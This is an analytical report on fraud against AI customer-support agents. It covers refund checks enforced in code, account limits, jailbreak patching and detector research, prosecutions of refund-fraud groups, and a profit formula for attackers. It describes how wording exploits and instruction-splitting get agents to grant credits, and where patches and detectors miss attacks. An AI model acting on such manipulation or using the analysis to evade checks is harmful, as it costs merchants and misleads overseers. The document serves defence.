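Suppose the lamp shop rebuilds its support agent so that the model can only propose a refund. The proposal contains an order number, an amount and a reason, such as "arrived damaged". Ordinary code takes the customer's identity from the login, not from anything the model has written, and then checks that:

- the order belongs to this customer and arrived within the last 30 days;
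- all refunds on the order, including this one, add up to no more than its price;
- the amount is no more than £30;
- the customer has had fewer than two damage refunds in the past year.

A late claim or a third damage claim goes to an employee. The code rejects anything else that fails.

| What the customer tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Typing text that gets the model to propose £500 | The code rejects it because of the £30 cap |
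| Asking for a second refund on the same £24 lamp | The code rejects it because the total would exceed the price |
| Pleading for a refund 40 days after delivery | An employee decides |
| Making a third damage claim in a year | An employee decides |
| Falsely claiming, for the first time, that a £24 lamp arrived cracked | The shop pays |

The shop could also cap the agent's total daily refunds. If refunds normally come to £200 a day and the code passes all further requests to staff once they reach £400, an unknown exploit can cost the shop at most £400 a day.

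The false claim gets through because every fact the code can check is true. The code can't check the reason, which the model fills in from what the customer says. Even a customer who admits they just dislike the lamp might get the model to record it as damaged.

### Limits on each account

The history check limits a lying customer to two damage refunds a year, worth at most £60, unless they get more accounts. Sun and colleagues recommend checking how often and how recently an account has claimed refunds without returning anything, and whether someone has already tried to get a refund on the same order.

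Such limits matter because accounts cost money. In one forum advertisement, bidding for an Amazon account with many past orders started at $15. A thief who used an account like that to get only one £24 gift card, and sold the card for 70% of its value, would receive about £17, leaving little profit. Ten gift cards from the same account would bring in about £168.

Thieves could often pass a clerk's identity check because most of the answers were in the profile of the account they had broken into. An AI agent that asked the same questions would offer no more protection. Sun and colleagues suggest asking for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, before showing the profile. The shop could also send refunds only to the card that paid for the order, so that a thief could not cash them out.

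New accounts are harder to deal with. Sun and colleagues advise merchants to consider investigating claims from accounts with little history, but honest first-time buyers also have little history. Clients of a refund service who use their own long-standing accounts will look like good customers until they have made several claims.

The agent also needs a record of earlier conversations so that it can check customers' claims about past decisions. Some fraudsters phoned a retailer twice within a few minutes and told the second clerk that the first had been processing a refund when the call dropped.

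### Which checks honest customers accept

Sun and colleagues discussed their proposals with two large American merchants, one of which worried about making shopping harder for honest customers. So the researchers' survey of 236 online workers covered other checks as well as demands for proof.

| Check | Minded | Would stop buying |
|---|---|---|
| Extra proof if the customer isn't returning the goods | 24.6% | 31.4% |
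| Returning expensive goods to a local shop | 19.9% | 14.0% |
| An investigation before the refund | 6.8% | 13.1% |
| A second email address or phone number for security alerts | 13.1% | 12.3% |
| An investigation, for expensive goods only | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| A PIN for spending gift cards | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| An identity check before a replacement goes to a new address | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Separate parcels for expensive goods | 5.5% | 6.4% |

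Shoppers disliked having to prove their honesty much more than the shop doing its own checks. Some resented being suspected, and one pointed out that it is hard to prove a parcel did not arrive. About a quarter of those who minded providing proof said they would still do it for valuable goods if it wasn't much trouble.

The survey answers are not always consistent, since more people said they would leave a shop over a request for proof than said they minded the request. The survey also measured only whether people would accept each check, and the researchers had no data from merchants on which checks reduce fraud.

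Sun and colleagues recommended asking for proof that was hard to forge, such as a video of the product beside a handwritten reference number. This is the least popular check, and it has become less useful, as the crab buyer in Suzhou has since faked a video with AI. Police reports can be forged too. A shop can phone the police station to verify a report, but that takes staff time.

Merchants can collect some evidence without involving the customer. Sun and colleagues suggest photographing goods as staff pack them, which makes it harder to claim that a box was empty or held the wrong item. But a photo of an intact lamp wouldn't show whether the lamp cracked in transit.

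### When a check costs more than the fraud

Suppose the lamp shop receives 1,000 damage claims for £24 lamps, and 50 of them are false. If it pays every claim, it loses £1,200 to fraud. Having an employee on £15 an hour spend five minutes reviewing each claim would cost £1,250, so the shop would lose money on the reviews even if the employee caught every false claim.

Ignoring any effect on honest customers, a review pays for itself when:

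*share of claims that are false × share of false claims the reviewer catches × refund > cost of the review*

If 5% of refund claims are false and a review catches half of those, a £1.25 review saves money only on refunds above £50. If cheap AI tools raised the share of false claims to 20%, that threshold would fall to £12.50.

A human reviewer may catch far fewer than half of fraudulent refund claims. Refund services made their money by deceiving human staff, and an employee who sees the same order record and photo as the AI agent has little more evidence. Review helps most when the employee can get new information, for example by calling the courier.

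A check costs even more if it drives honest customers away. If the shop demanded proof from everyone, and only a tenth of the 31% who said they would leave did so, it would lose about 30 of its 950 honest claimants. At £40 of future profit each, that would cancel out the £1,200 saving.

It can therefore make sense to pay small claims automatically, as Taobao reportedly did for claims up to 20 yuan. But people who share information about retailers will find the limit and claim just below it. To counter this, the shop could review one in 20 small claims at random. This would cost about £60 per 1,000 claims and give the shop an estimate of how many claims are false, which it needs to set the limit.

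### Why a patched model can still fail

A company can't permanently fix a model by correcting one faulty line, as a programmer can with a wrong calculation in refund code. Blocking one wording of a trick may leave a paraphrase working, and blocking too broadly turns away honest customers. If the lamp shop told its agent to refuse anyone who mentioned a manager's approval, the agent would also refuse customers who really had it.

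Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in *PatchBench*. They collected jailbreaks that had worked on particular open models, then applied four patching methods that adjust a model's internal signals while it runs. They tested each patch on the original request, 19 variants with the same harmful aim, including translations and misspellings, and 10 harmless requests that shared the original's wording or structure.

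One method raised the share of harmful requests that a small Google model refused from 18% to 87%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests refused from 1% to 72%. Among the best results, another method got a small Qwen model to refuse 92.5% of harmful requests and only 6% of harmless ones. Across all the methods and the four models in the main test, between 4% and 42% of harmful requests still got past the patch.

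General tests can miss a patch's effect on harmless requests. On one Llama model, a patch lowered the score on a standard knowledge test by less than a tenth of a percentage point but raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 26 percentage points. A shop should therefore test a patch on honest messages that resemble the attack. The exact rates do not carry over to refund agents, because Canesse and colleagues studied requests about matters such as weapons and hacking, and most shops that rent a model cannot adjust its internal signals.

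A separate detector is quicker to update than the model. Piet and colleagues note that retraining a leading model is so slow and expensive that its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. *Rapid Response* (2024) had already shown that a detector could learn from a few examples of a new attack. Retraining it on those examples and automatically generated variants greatly reduced the success of similar attacks, with only a modest increase in the number of harmless requests blocked.

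The weekly retraining that Piet and colleagues tested is less useful against completely new attacks. For those, they tried separating the suspected jailbreak from the user's question and attaching it to other questions that a model should refuse. If the model answers those too, the text is probably a jailbreak. This method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector at the same false-alarm rate, but it caught some new types that the detector missed.

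The lamp shop could adapt this idea by sending a suspicious message to a test copy of its agent, but attaching it to a different order. If the agent refunds an order that doesn't qualify, the wording is probably an exploit. The test wouldn't expose a false claim about a cracked lamp, because an honest one would also get a refund on many other orders.

Patched systems also need regular testing by people. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes detectors built for commercial use, warns that relying on automated tests alone can produce a defence that fits only those tests. The developers also found that ordinary bugs in the surrounding software could let jailbreaks through. If an update stops some messages from reaching a detector, the detector can't catch jailbreaks in them.

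All of this takes time, but the shop can stop the losses before it understands the exploit. If damage refunds suddenly double, it can switch off the refund tool and send every claim to staff while it looks for the cause. Honest customers would wait longer, but automatic payouts would stop within minutes of someone noticing the increase.

### Prosecutions and lawsuits

In October 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against ten men, aged 20 to 27, over the Artemis Refund Group. According to Amazon, six defendants were sentenced in September 2025, and the two leaders got 37 and 30 months in prison.

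Button and colleagues found that the indictment caused only temporary panic among refund sellers. Forum members generally thought police would give refund fraud low priority because it is non-violent and mainly affects large companies. The researchers recommend publicising arrests to challenge this belief.

The researchers' data do not show whether the indictment reduced fraud. On both forums they studied, members started the most threads in 2023, the year of the indictment. The 2024 count was lower partly because the researchers stopped collecting forum posts that autumn. Most of the Telegram posts they collected date from 2024, so the discussion continued after the indictment.

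Removing one seller may also make room for another, as when the man behind Ressu Refunds took over Simple Refunds. Both operators eventually went to prison, but the people they had taught could still use what they had learned.

Retailers can also sue. Amazon's *Dismantling the fraud-as-a-service industry* describes how a lawsuit against the refund group REKK revealed its operator's identity. He did not defend the case, so Amazon won a $2 million judgment. Lithuanian authorities arrested him and seized about €6 million in assets. Microsoft also used a civil suit to identify some of the people behind Storm-2139.

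In September 2025 Amazon sued five more groups: Mario Refunds, A$O, Plugged, Kanan and Wave. Amazon says that all five either closed or publicly promised to stop targeting it, but does not say how many closed. A group that keeps that promise can still defraud other retailers, so the lawsuits Amazon counts as a success might only have moved the fraud elsewhere.

Amazon also sent a large number of warning letters to the groups' users. The letters may deter clients more than lawsuits deter sellers, because many clients have jobs or studies to protect and used their own names and addresses. No one has published figures on how many clients stopped.

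Other groups were still active months later. In April 2026, Amazon sued a group known as RBK over fake police reports. Adlin (2026) reports in *Amazon Suit Alleges $4M Fraud By 'Refund Abuse' Ring* that the group allegedly obtained $4 million in products. RBK had over 1,000 Telegram subscribers, and an investigator posing as a client helped expose it, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon sued a Kazakhstan-based scam ring that used fake police reports* (2026). The group's channel appears to have gone offline.

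Prosecutors also pursue people who exploit software flaws without deceiving a clerk. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Men Indicted in Nationwide Refund and Payment Processing “Glitch” Scheme* describes charges of wire fraud and money laundering over millions of dollars in refunds obtained through payment systems. The case suggests that someone who repeatedly used a flaw in an AI agent's tools to get payouts could be prosecuted even if they called it a glitch, although this case did not involve AI and an indictment is only an accusation.

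Legal action is too slow to stop a particular exploit, but it can discourage people from running or using refund services.

### Whether crime falls or moves after a takedown

Between 28 and 30 January 2025, police took down Nulled and Cracked. *Cybercrime Forums “Cracked” and “Nulled” Taken Down* (Riehle, 2025) calls them the two largest cybercrime forums in the world. German police led the eight-country operation. SecureWorld (2025) reports two arrests and the seizure of 17 servers and about €300,000. Police also shut down Sellix, a payment processor the forums used. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cracked and Nulled Marketplaces Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports at least 17 million American victims, but that figure covers every kind of crime on the forums, including trade in stolen data.

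Most of the conversation about refund fraud was already happening on Telegram. A few months earlier, Button and colleagues had collected about 124,000 posts from the two forums and more than 370,000 from Telegram. The forums still helped clients find sellers, because they linked to more than 2,000 Telegram groups, channels and accounts. Losing the forums may therefore have hurt new sellers more than those who already had a following, though Cracked was back by April.

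Nobody has measured refund fraud before and after this takedown. The best comparison is with DDoS-for-hire services, which charge customers a few dollars to knock a website or a rival gamer offline by flooding the connection with traffic. In December 2022 police seized the websites of the 48 largest services, about half of those operating. They seized another 13 web addresses the following May.

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that 25 of the 48 services returned after the first round, typically within a day, but their new sites attracted 80–90% less traffic than the old ones. Some operators of the 23 that never came back said they were leaving the business. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, then recovered within about six weeks. Some of that fall may have been seasonal, since attacks often decline around Christmas.

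The second round of police takedowns had no clear effect on attacks, and every service it hit came back. The people still in business by then may have been the most committed. Two services that survived both rounds accounted for more than half of the attacks that services reported. New, smaller services replaced much of what the police had removed.

Criminologists call the movement of crime to another place or target *displacement*. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) distinguishes it from *adaptation*, in which criminals change their methods to get around a control. The attacks that resumed through new services are displacement, while RBK's alleged forgery of police reports looks like adaptation. But the police still achieved something, because 23 services closed for good and there were fewer attacks for several weeks.

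A refund service could probably recover from a takedown faster than a DDoS service, because it needs little more than a chat account. It would still have to persuade clients that the new account belonged to the old seller. Police also struggle to reach operators in some countries. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) gives this as one reason takedowns and a few arrests have limited effect, and suggests looking for ways to make criminal markets work less well.

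British police have run fake DDoS services that warned people who registered. The sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest faded within about a week of its peak. Search advertisements had a longer effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on advertisements warning potential customers that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while those on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

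Button and colleagues recommend that retailers create fake refund sellers to gather evidence. The fake sellers could also worsen the lemons problem by making clients less willing to trust real ones. This would mainly discourage new clients, since those who already have a reliable seller would have little reason to worry.

The researchers also want retailers to share a database of known fraudsters, which would make it harder for them to move from one shop to the next. They suggest modelling it on the database run by Cifas, which funded their study and so has an interest in the idea. A shared record could expose someone who makes one false claim at each of 20 shops, a pattern that no single shop can see. It could also spread one shop's mistake to the other 19, so honest customers would need a way to challenge an entry.

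## What attacker costs and profits predict

Refund caps, account checks, patches and arrests each reduce a different part of an attacker's earnings. Nobody who exploits deployed agents for money has published their financial records, but a short formula can show which parts matter most. The formula is new and the example uses invented numbers, so the results are illustrations, not estimates.

### The profit from one exploit

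Suppose somebody finds wording that gets a shop's support agent to grant a $40 credit it should have refused, and the wording works once in 20 attempts. The attacker's profit is:

*profit = rT(pg − c − qL) − D*

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r | Attempts a day | 200 |
| T | Exploit lifetime in days | 10 |
| p | Share of attempts that succeed | 5% |
| g | Gain from each success | $40 |
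| c | Cost of each attempt | $0.10 |
| q | Chance that an attempt leads to punishment | 0 |
| L | Cost of the punishment | Not needed while q is 0 |
| D | Cost of discovering the exploit | Left out at first |

The attacker makes 2,000 attempts in ten days. Each attempt brings in $2 on average (5% of $40) and costs 10 cents, so the attacker makes a profit of $3,800 before discovery costs. If the shop caps each credit at $10, each attempt brings in 50 cents on average and that profit falls to $800.

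A seller who makes the same attempts for clients and takes 20% of each $40 credit earns $600, because each attempt brings in 40 cents and still costs 10 cents. Matching the $3,800 would take more than six times as many attempts. Selling therefore makes sense mainly when clients supply something the seller lacks, such as accounts.

The result depends heavily on the cost of an attempt. Writing the message costs almost nothing. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that most of the models it tested could generate a deceptive email tailored to its victim for less than half a cent. Some attackers avoid even that cost by hijacking a company's AI account and leaving the company with the bill, according to Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026).

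The attacker's time costs more. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) models a scammer who values each hour at the wage they could have earned elsewhere. If each attempt on the shop took five minutes of a person's time, at $15 an hour, the $3,800 would fall to $1,300. Making 200 attempts a day would also take nearly 17 hours, so the example only works if software holds the conversations.

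Accounts can cost more still. If the attacker needs $15 accounts and the shop blocks each one after ten attempts, the profit falls to $800. If the shop blocks them after seven, the attacker loses money. Some frauds also need props. In the forums that Sun and colleagues studied, a parcel weighted to pass for a returned product usually cost $10 to $15, and a disposable card number to leave as security cost $10. Those prices are small compared with the value of a $1,000 laptop, but they far exceed the return for an attacker who expects $2 from each attempt.

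Even a small legal risk matters. If getting caught costs the attacker $10,000, a 38% chance of being caught at some point in the ten days offsets the $3,800.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a similar calculation for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. It multiplies 10 groups by 200 attacks per group a year, a 6.4% success rate and $0.8 million of harm per success, for a total of about $102 million of harm a year. It then checks whether these assumptions imply believable incomes for the criminals, and estimates about $210,000 a year for each gang member before costs.

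The same check casts doubt on the $3,800. An attacker who always had another exploit ready would make $380 a day, or nearly $139,000 a year. That is more than most legal jobs pay, and the work requires little training. Either many other people would start doing it, or the example overstates what the attacker earns.

### What happens when the exploit becomes public

If the shop patches the exploit after *K* payouts, it loses at most *Kg*, however many people take part. If *K* is 100, the lone attacker in the example collects all 100 credits in ten days, and the shop loses $4,000.

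If the attacker instead posts the wording on a forum and 49 people join in at the same pace, the group collects 100 credits in less than five hours. Each person gets two credits, worth $80 in total. An attacker who spent $500 finding the exploit would make $3,300 by keeping it secret but lose more than $400 by posting it.

People who have invested in an exploit will therefore probably keep it to themselves, as the Grok attacker tried to do. Most exploits that appear in public probably come from people who found them with little effort or want an audience.

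Publicity costs the shop nothing extra in this example, but only because the patch comes immediately after the hundredth payout. If the shop needs another day, the lone attacker gets ten more credits, worth $400, while the group of 50 gets 500 more, worth $20,000. The Australian tax office had a similar delay when it noticed false GST claims months before it could stop them. The hundred-payout limit also fails if the shop doesn't recognise the payouts as fraud, as when customers lie about cracked lamps.

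In *A Profitless Endeavor*, Herley and Florêncio (2008) compared phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords, to fishing in waters open to everyone. They argued that each theft leaves less money for phishers to steal and makes victims more careful with what they have left, while new phishers keep arriving until the average one earns no more than they could in another job.

Suppose 10 people exploiting shops take a total of $10,000 a week, 20 people take $12,000, and 30 take only $9,000 because the shops tighten their rules. Average weekly earnings fall from $1,000 to $600 and then to $300 per person. If these people could earn $600 a week elsewhere, the number of exploiters settles at 20. If a new tool then lets in people who could earn only $300 a week elsewhere, the number rises to 30 and the total stolen falls by a quarter. Herley and Florêncio concluded that easier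 phishing leads to lower total losses, and that a rise in phishing emails is a sign that phishers are failing.

That conclusion holds only once a target is crowded. As the number of people in the example rises from 10 to 20, each newcomer adds to the total. Deployed agents are new and there is little sign that attackers are crowding them, so cheaper attacks would probably increase losses at first. Herley and Florêncio themselves mention English privateers who made unusually high profits raiding Spanish and French ships after 1625, because danger and poor information kept others away. Competition removed those profits within four years.

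Large retailers may also keep their refund policies generous despite the fraud, in which case the money available to attackers would shrink more slowly than the theory assumes.

### How language models change the calculation

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simpler formula, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and developing the exploit. A program with 10,000 users is easier to break into than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times easier. Criminals have therefore concentrated on popular software and neglected the "long tail" of programs with few users, even though these are less well protected.

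The paper argues that language models change this by reducing the cost of finding a flaw, which makes small targets worth attacking. The models can also tailor an attack to each victim, for example by reading a person's email for blackmail material instead of demanding a standard ransom. Their mistakes matter little, since an attacker whose attempts fail 10% of the time loses only about 10% of the value.

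To test the first idea, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported 54 possible flaws. The researchers checked each by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. The model cost $270 to run, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting the researchers' time. They judged this still too expensive for a criminal, but expected prices to fall.

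*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) makes a similar argument about victims too small to interest today's gangs. Its prototype could carry out a whole attack for about 70 cents, but that is only the cost of running the software, and nobody paid a ransom.

Later research came closer to measuring a profit. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Carlini, studied *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency without human approval. They ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, using a simulated copy of the blockchain. GPT-5 found two flaws worth $3,694 in total and cost $3,476 to run, leaving $218. The average attempt cost $1.22 and brought in $1.30.

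Small changes in cost therefore have a large effect on profit. Across four generations of Claude models, the amount of text a model had to process for a successful exploit fell by about 70%. If the $3,476 bill fell by the same percentage, the profit would rise from $218 to about $2,650.

Other tests of smart contracts give conflicting results on how capable the models are. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), five AI agents tried to reproduce 22 real thefts, each with up to six hours per theft, and none managed a profitable attack. In the newer *CyberChainBench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 got an exploit score of 36.6% at 37 cents a case. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at 12 times the cost, so an attacker would lose little by using the cheaper model. But these cases all contained a known flaw, and the costs exclude searching through contracts that have none.

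### Does this apply to a $40 refund?

Cheaper discovery should also make exploits with small payouts worth finding. In the example, each successful attempt on the shop's agent earns $38 after the cost of the failures. Suppose a small shop would notice after only five payouts, so an exploit there is worth $190. Only the large shop is worth attacking if discovery costs $1,000, but both are if it costs $50.

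Nobody has measured the cost of finding an exploit in a deployed agent. GPT-5 cost $1,738 for each vulnerable smart contract it found, and at that price the attacker would need 46 payouts of $40 to break even. If payouts were capped at $10, the attacker would need 218, more than twice as many as the shop would pay before patching. Wording that fools a model may be far cheaper to find than a software flaw, since contest sponsors got successful attacks for a few dollars each. But the sponsors did not pay for all the time participants spent, and participants did not have to avoid being blocked.

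Tailoring an attack helps less with refund claims than with blackmail. A blackmailer who reads a victim's email may discover a secret worth thousands of dollars. Someone claiming a refund can tailor the story to the shop's policy, which raises the chance of success, *p*, but not the gain, *g*, because the refund still can't exceed the price of the order or the agent's cap.

Carlini and colleagues also assume that an attacker who fails loses only the money spent on the attempt. That is true of a program that inspects source code on the attacker's own computer, but a failed conversation with a support agent leaves a record, and after enough failures the attacker can lose the account.

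Small payouts can add up. Home of Direct Commerce's *80 per cent of retail fraud uses AI and returns abuse rising* reports that Forter stopped an $800,000 fraud ring that bought cheap items, used AI to fake pictures of damage, and received instant refunds while keeping the goods. At $40 each, that would be 20,000 refunds. The $800,000 figure is Forter's own, and the article doesn't specify whether AI agents or simple automatic rules approved the refunds. If the figure is roughly right, low limits on each refund are not enough to deter organised groups.

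### Five predictions

The formula leads to five predictions about which agents people will exploit and how. Nobody has tested them on deployed agents in ordinary use, so "supported" in this table means supported by evidence from other systems.

| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Attackers start with large, generous companies | Supported for refund fraud |
| A low success rate is enough when attempts are cheap | Supported in simulated attacks on smart contracts |
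| An agent product used by many companies makes an exploit reusable | Untested outside contests and simulations |
| Attackers move to weaker targets | Supported for refund fraud |
| Paid services appear only where payouts repeat | Contradicted, except for services paid by commission |

**Attackers will probably target large, generous companies first.** An attacker pays to find an exploit once, so it earns more against a company that will pay out many times. A large retailer also handles so many real refunds that it may take longer to notice false ones, and a generous one approves more claims. Refund services already choose large retailers for their generosity. Similarly, in Xiao and colleagues' tests, the money an exploit brought in depended mainly on how much the smart contract held and had no clear link to how complicated the exploit was.

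The evidence on AI agents is much weaker. Amazon and Chipotle appear in the known cases, but reporters are more likely to write about famous companies, and the chatbot that offered 80% off belonged to a small business. A security executive quoted in Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* (2026) only predicts that hackers will concentrate on agents run by companies, because most agents are there.

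Small merchants can also lose money when attackers target a large company for its generous refunds. A Chinese shopping platform, for example, may automatically approve a refund at a fruit seller's expense.

**Attacks can be profitable even when few succeed.** An attacker breaks even when the success rate equals the cost of an attempt, including legal risk, divided by the gain from a success. In the example, this is 10 cents divided by $40, or one success in 400. GPT-5 made a profit exploiting smart contracts with about one success in 1,425. Success rates in most tests of AI agents are far above both figures, so an agent that resists 95% of attacks could still be worth attacking.

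The calculation changes if the attacker has to buy something first. Suppose an attacker buys a $40 lamp just to claim a refund, and can resell it for $28. A successful claim earns $28, because the shop returns the $40 and the attacker sells the lamp. A failed claim loses $12. The attacker has to succeed 30% of the time to break even, even if the conversation is free.

Refund services avoid this problem because their clients buy things they want, such as a laptop, and still have them if the claim fails. This gives the services an advantage over a lone attacker who uses a program to send thousands of messages. It also suggests that the cheapest targets for automation will be agents that give credits or bonuses without requiring a purchase.

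**One exploit at many companies.** If 20 shops rent the same support agent and each patches an exploit after 100 payouts, an attacker who can use it at all of them can make $76,000 instead of $3,800 from one shop, for the same discovery cost. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) describes similar scaling among AI agents that trade shares. Posting one false news item cost less than a cent, and in the researchers' simulation it made each agent that read it place trades of about $16,000. When ten times as many agents read it, they placed ten times the trades, at no extra cost to the attacker.

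But the attacker in that study could not easily collect any money, because profiting from the trades required capital and access to a broker. Likewise, the attacker targeting the 20 shops would need an account, and perhaps an order, at each one.

The benefit of reusing an exploit is easier to see in smart contracts. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both exploited the same flaw, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulated funds and Claude took $3.5 million, because Claude attacked many more of the contracts with the flaw. Contests have shown that some attack wordings also work on several AI models. Zhang found that splitting an instruction into harmless-looking pieces worked most consistently across customer-service agents.

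This may work less well on real shops, because they give their agents different instructions and limits. Zhang's success rates varied far more between businesses than between models. The supplier of a shared product could also protect every shop at once. If the supplier watched all 20 shops and patched after 100 payouts in total, the attacker would be back to making $3,800.

**Moving to weaker targets.** An attacker has no reason to attack a strict shop if a lenient one pays more. In the example, a shop with a $40 cap is nearly five times as profitable to attack as one with a $10 cap, provided that finding a new exploit costs little. Members of refund-fraud channels behave this way, telling each other which retailers have tightened their rules. Sun and colleagues also found that clients of one well-known seller posted refunds from 25 merchants, five of which were not on the seller's list,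 so sellers try new targets when clients ask.

But they rarely move to a very different crime. Of 49,720 people involved in refund fraud on the forums, only 0.14% were also active in phishing and 0.01% in ransomware. Sun and colleagues suggest that refund fraud needs different skills. If shops made refund fraud unprofitable, many of these people might look for another retailer or stop. Others might turn to related crimes, since about a quarter of the group were already involved with stolen passwords and accounts.

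**Paid services should appear only where an exploit pays out repeatedly.** A seller on commission needs a steady supply of successful claims. The seller in the example makes $600 in ten days, so an exploit that cost $1,000 to find would have to last at least 17 days to pay for itself. Refund services fit this prediction because false claims about missing parcels have worked for years against hundreds of retailers.

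But people also sell things that don't make money for the buyer. A seller can charge for a tutorial that doesn't work, and some criminals paid for jailbreak services that earned them no money directly. These sellers only need buyers who expect to make money, so they can appear before anyone has found a repeatable way to exploit an agent. Advertisements for agent exploits would then be poor evidence that the exploits exist.

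### Why a market might not develop

Small gains, fast patches, traceable accounts and free sharing could each discourage attackers, and together they could leave almost nothing to earn. If the shop capped credits at $10 and patched the exploit in two days, and the attacker needed a new 14-cent account for every attempt, the attacker's earnings would fall from $3,800 to $104. A 2% chance of a $5,000 penalty, an expected loss of $100, would cancel nearly all of that. If the exploit's wording was also free on a forum, nobody would pay a seller for it.

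However, Herley and Florêncio note that gamblers and badly informed people carry on at a loss, like prospectors in a gold rush who each expect to be the lucky one. A few screenshots of large refunds could keep newcomers trying long after the average attempt stopped being profitable. These people would waste a shop's time and lose it some money, but they would be poor suppliers for a market.

The objections are convincing for wording tricks and software flaws, because the shop can recognise a copied message or fix its code. They are less convincing for false claims, because no patch stops those and tracing the account helps little if the shop can't prove that its owner lied. A customer who lies about their own order also doesn't need to buy an account, find an exploit or pay a seller.

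Such a customer can't repeat the lie very often, so false claims may never support much of a market in exploits. They could still cost a shop more than such a market would. If 1% of a shop's 100,000 customers each made one false $40 claim a year, the shop would lose $40,000 a year, ten times what it lost to the attacker with 100 credits.
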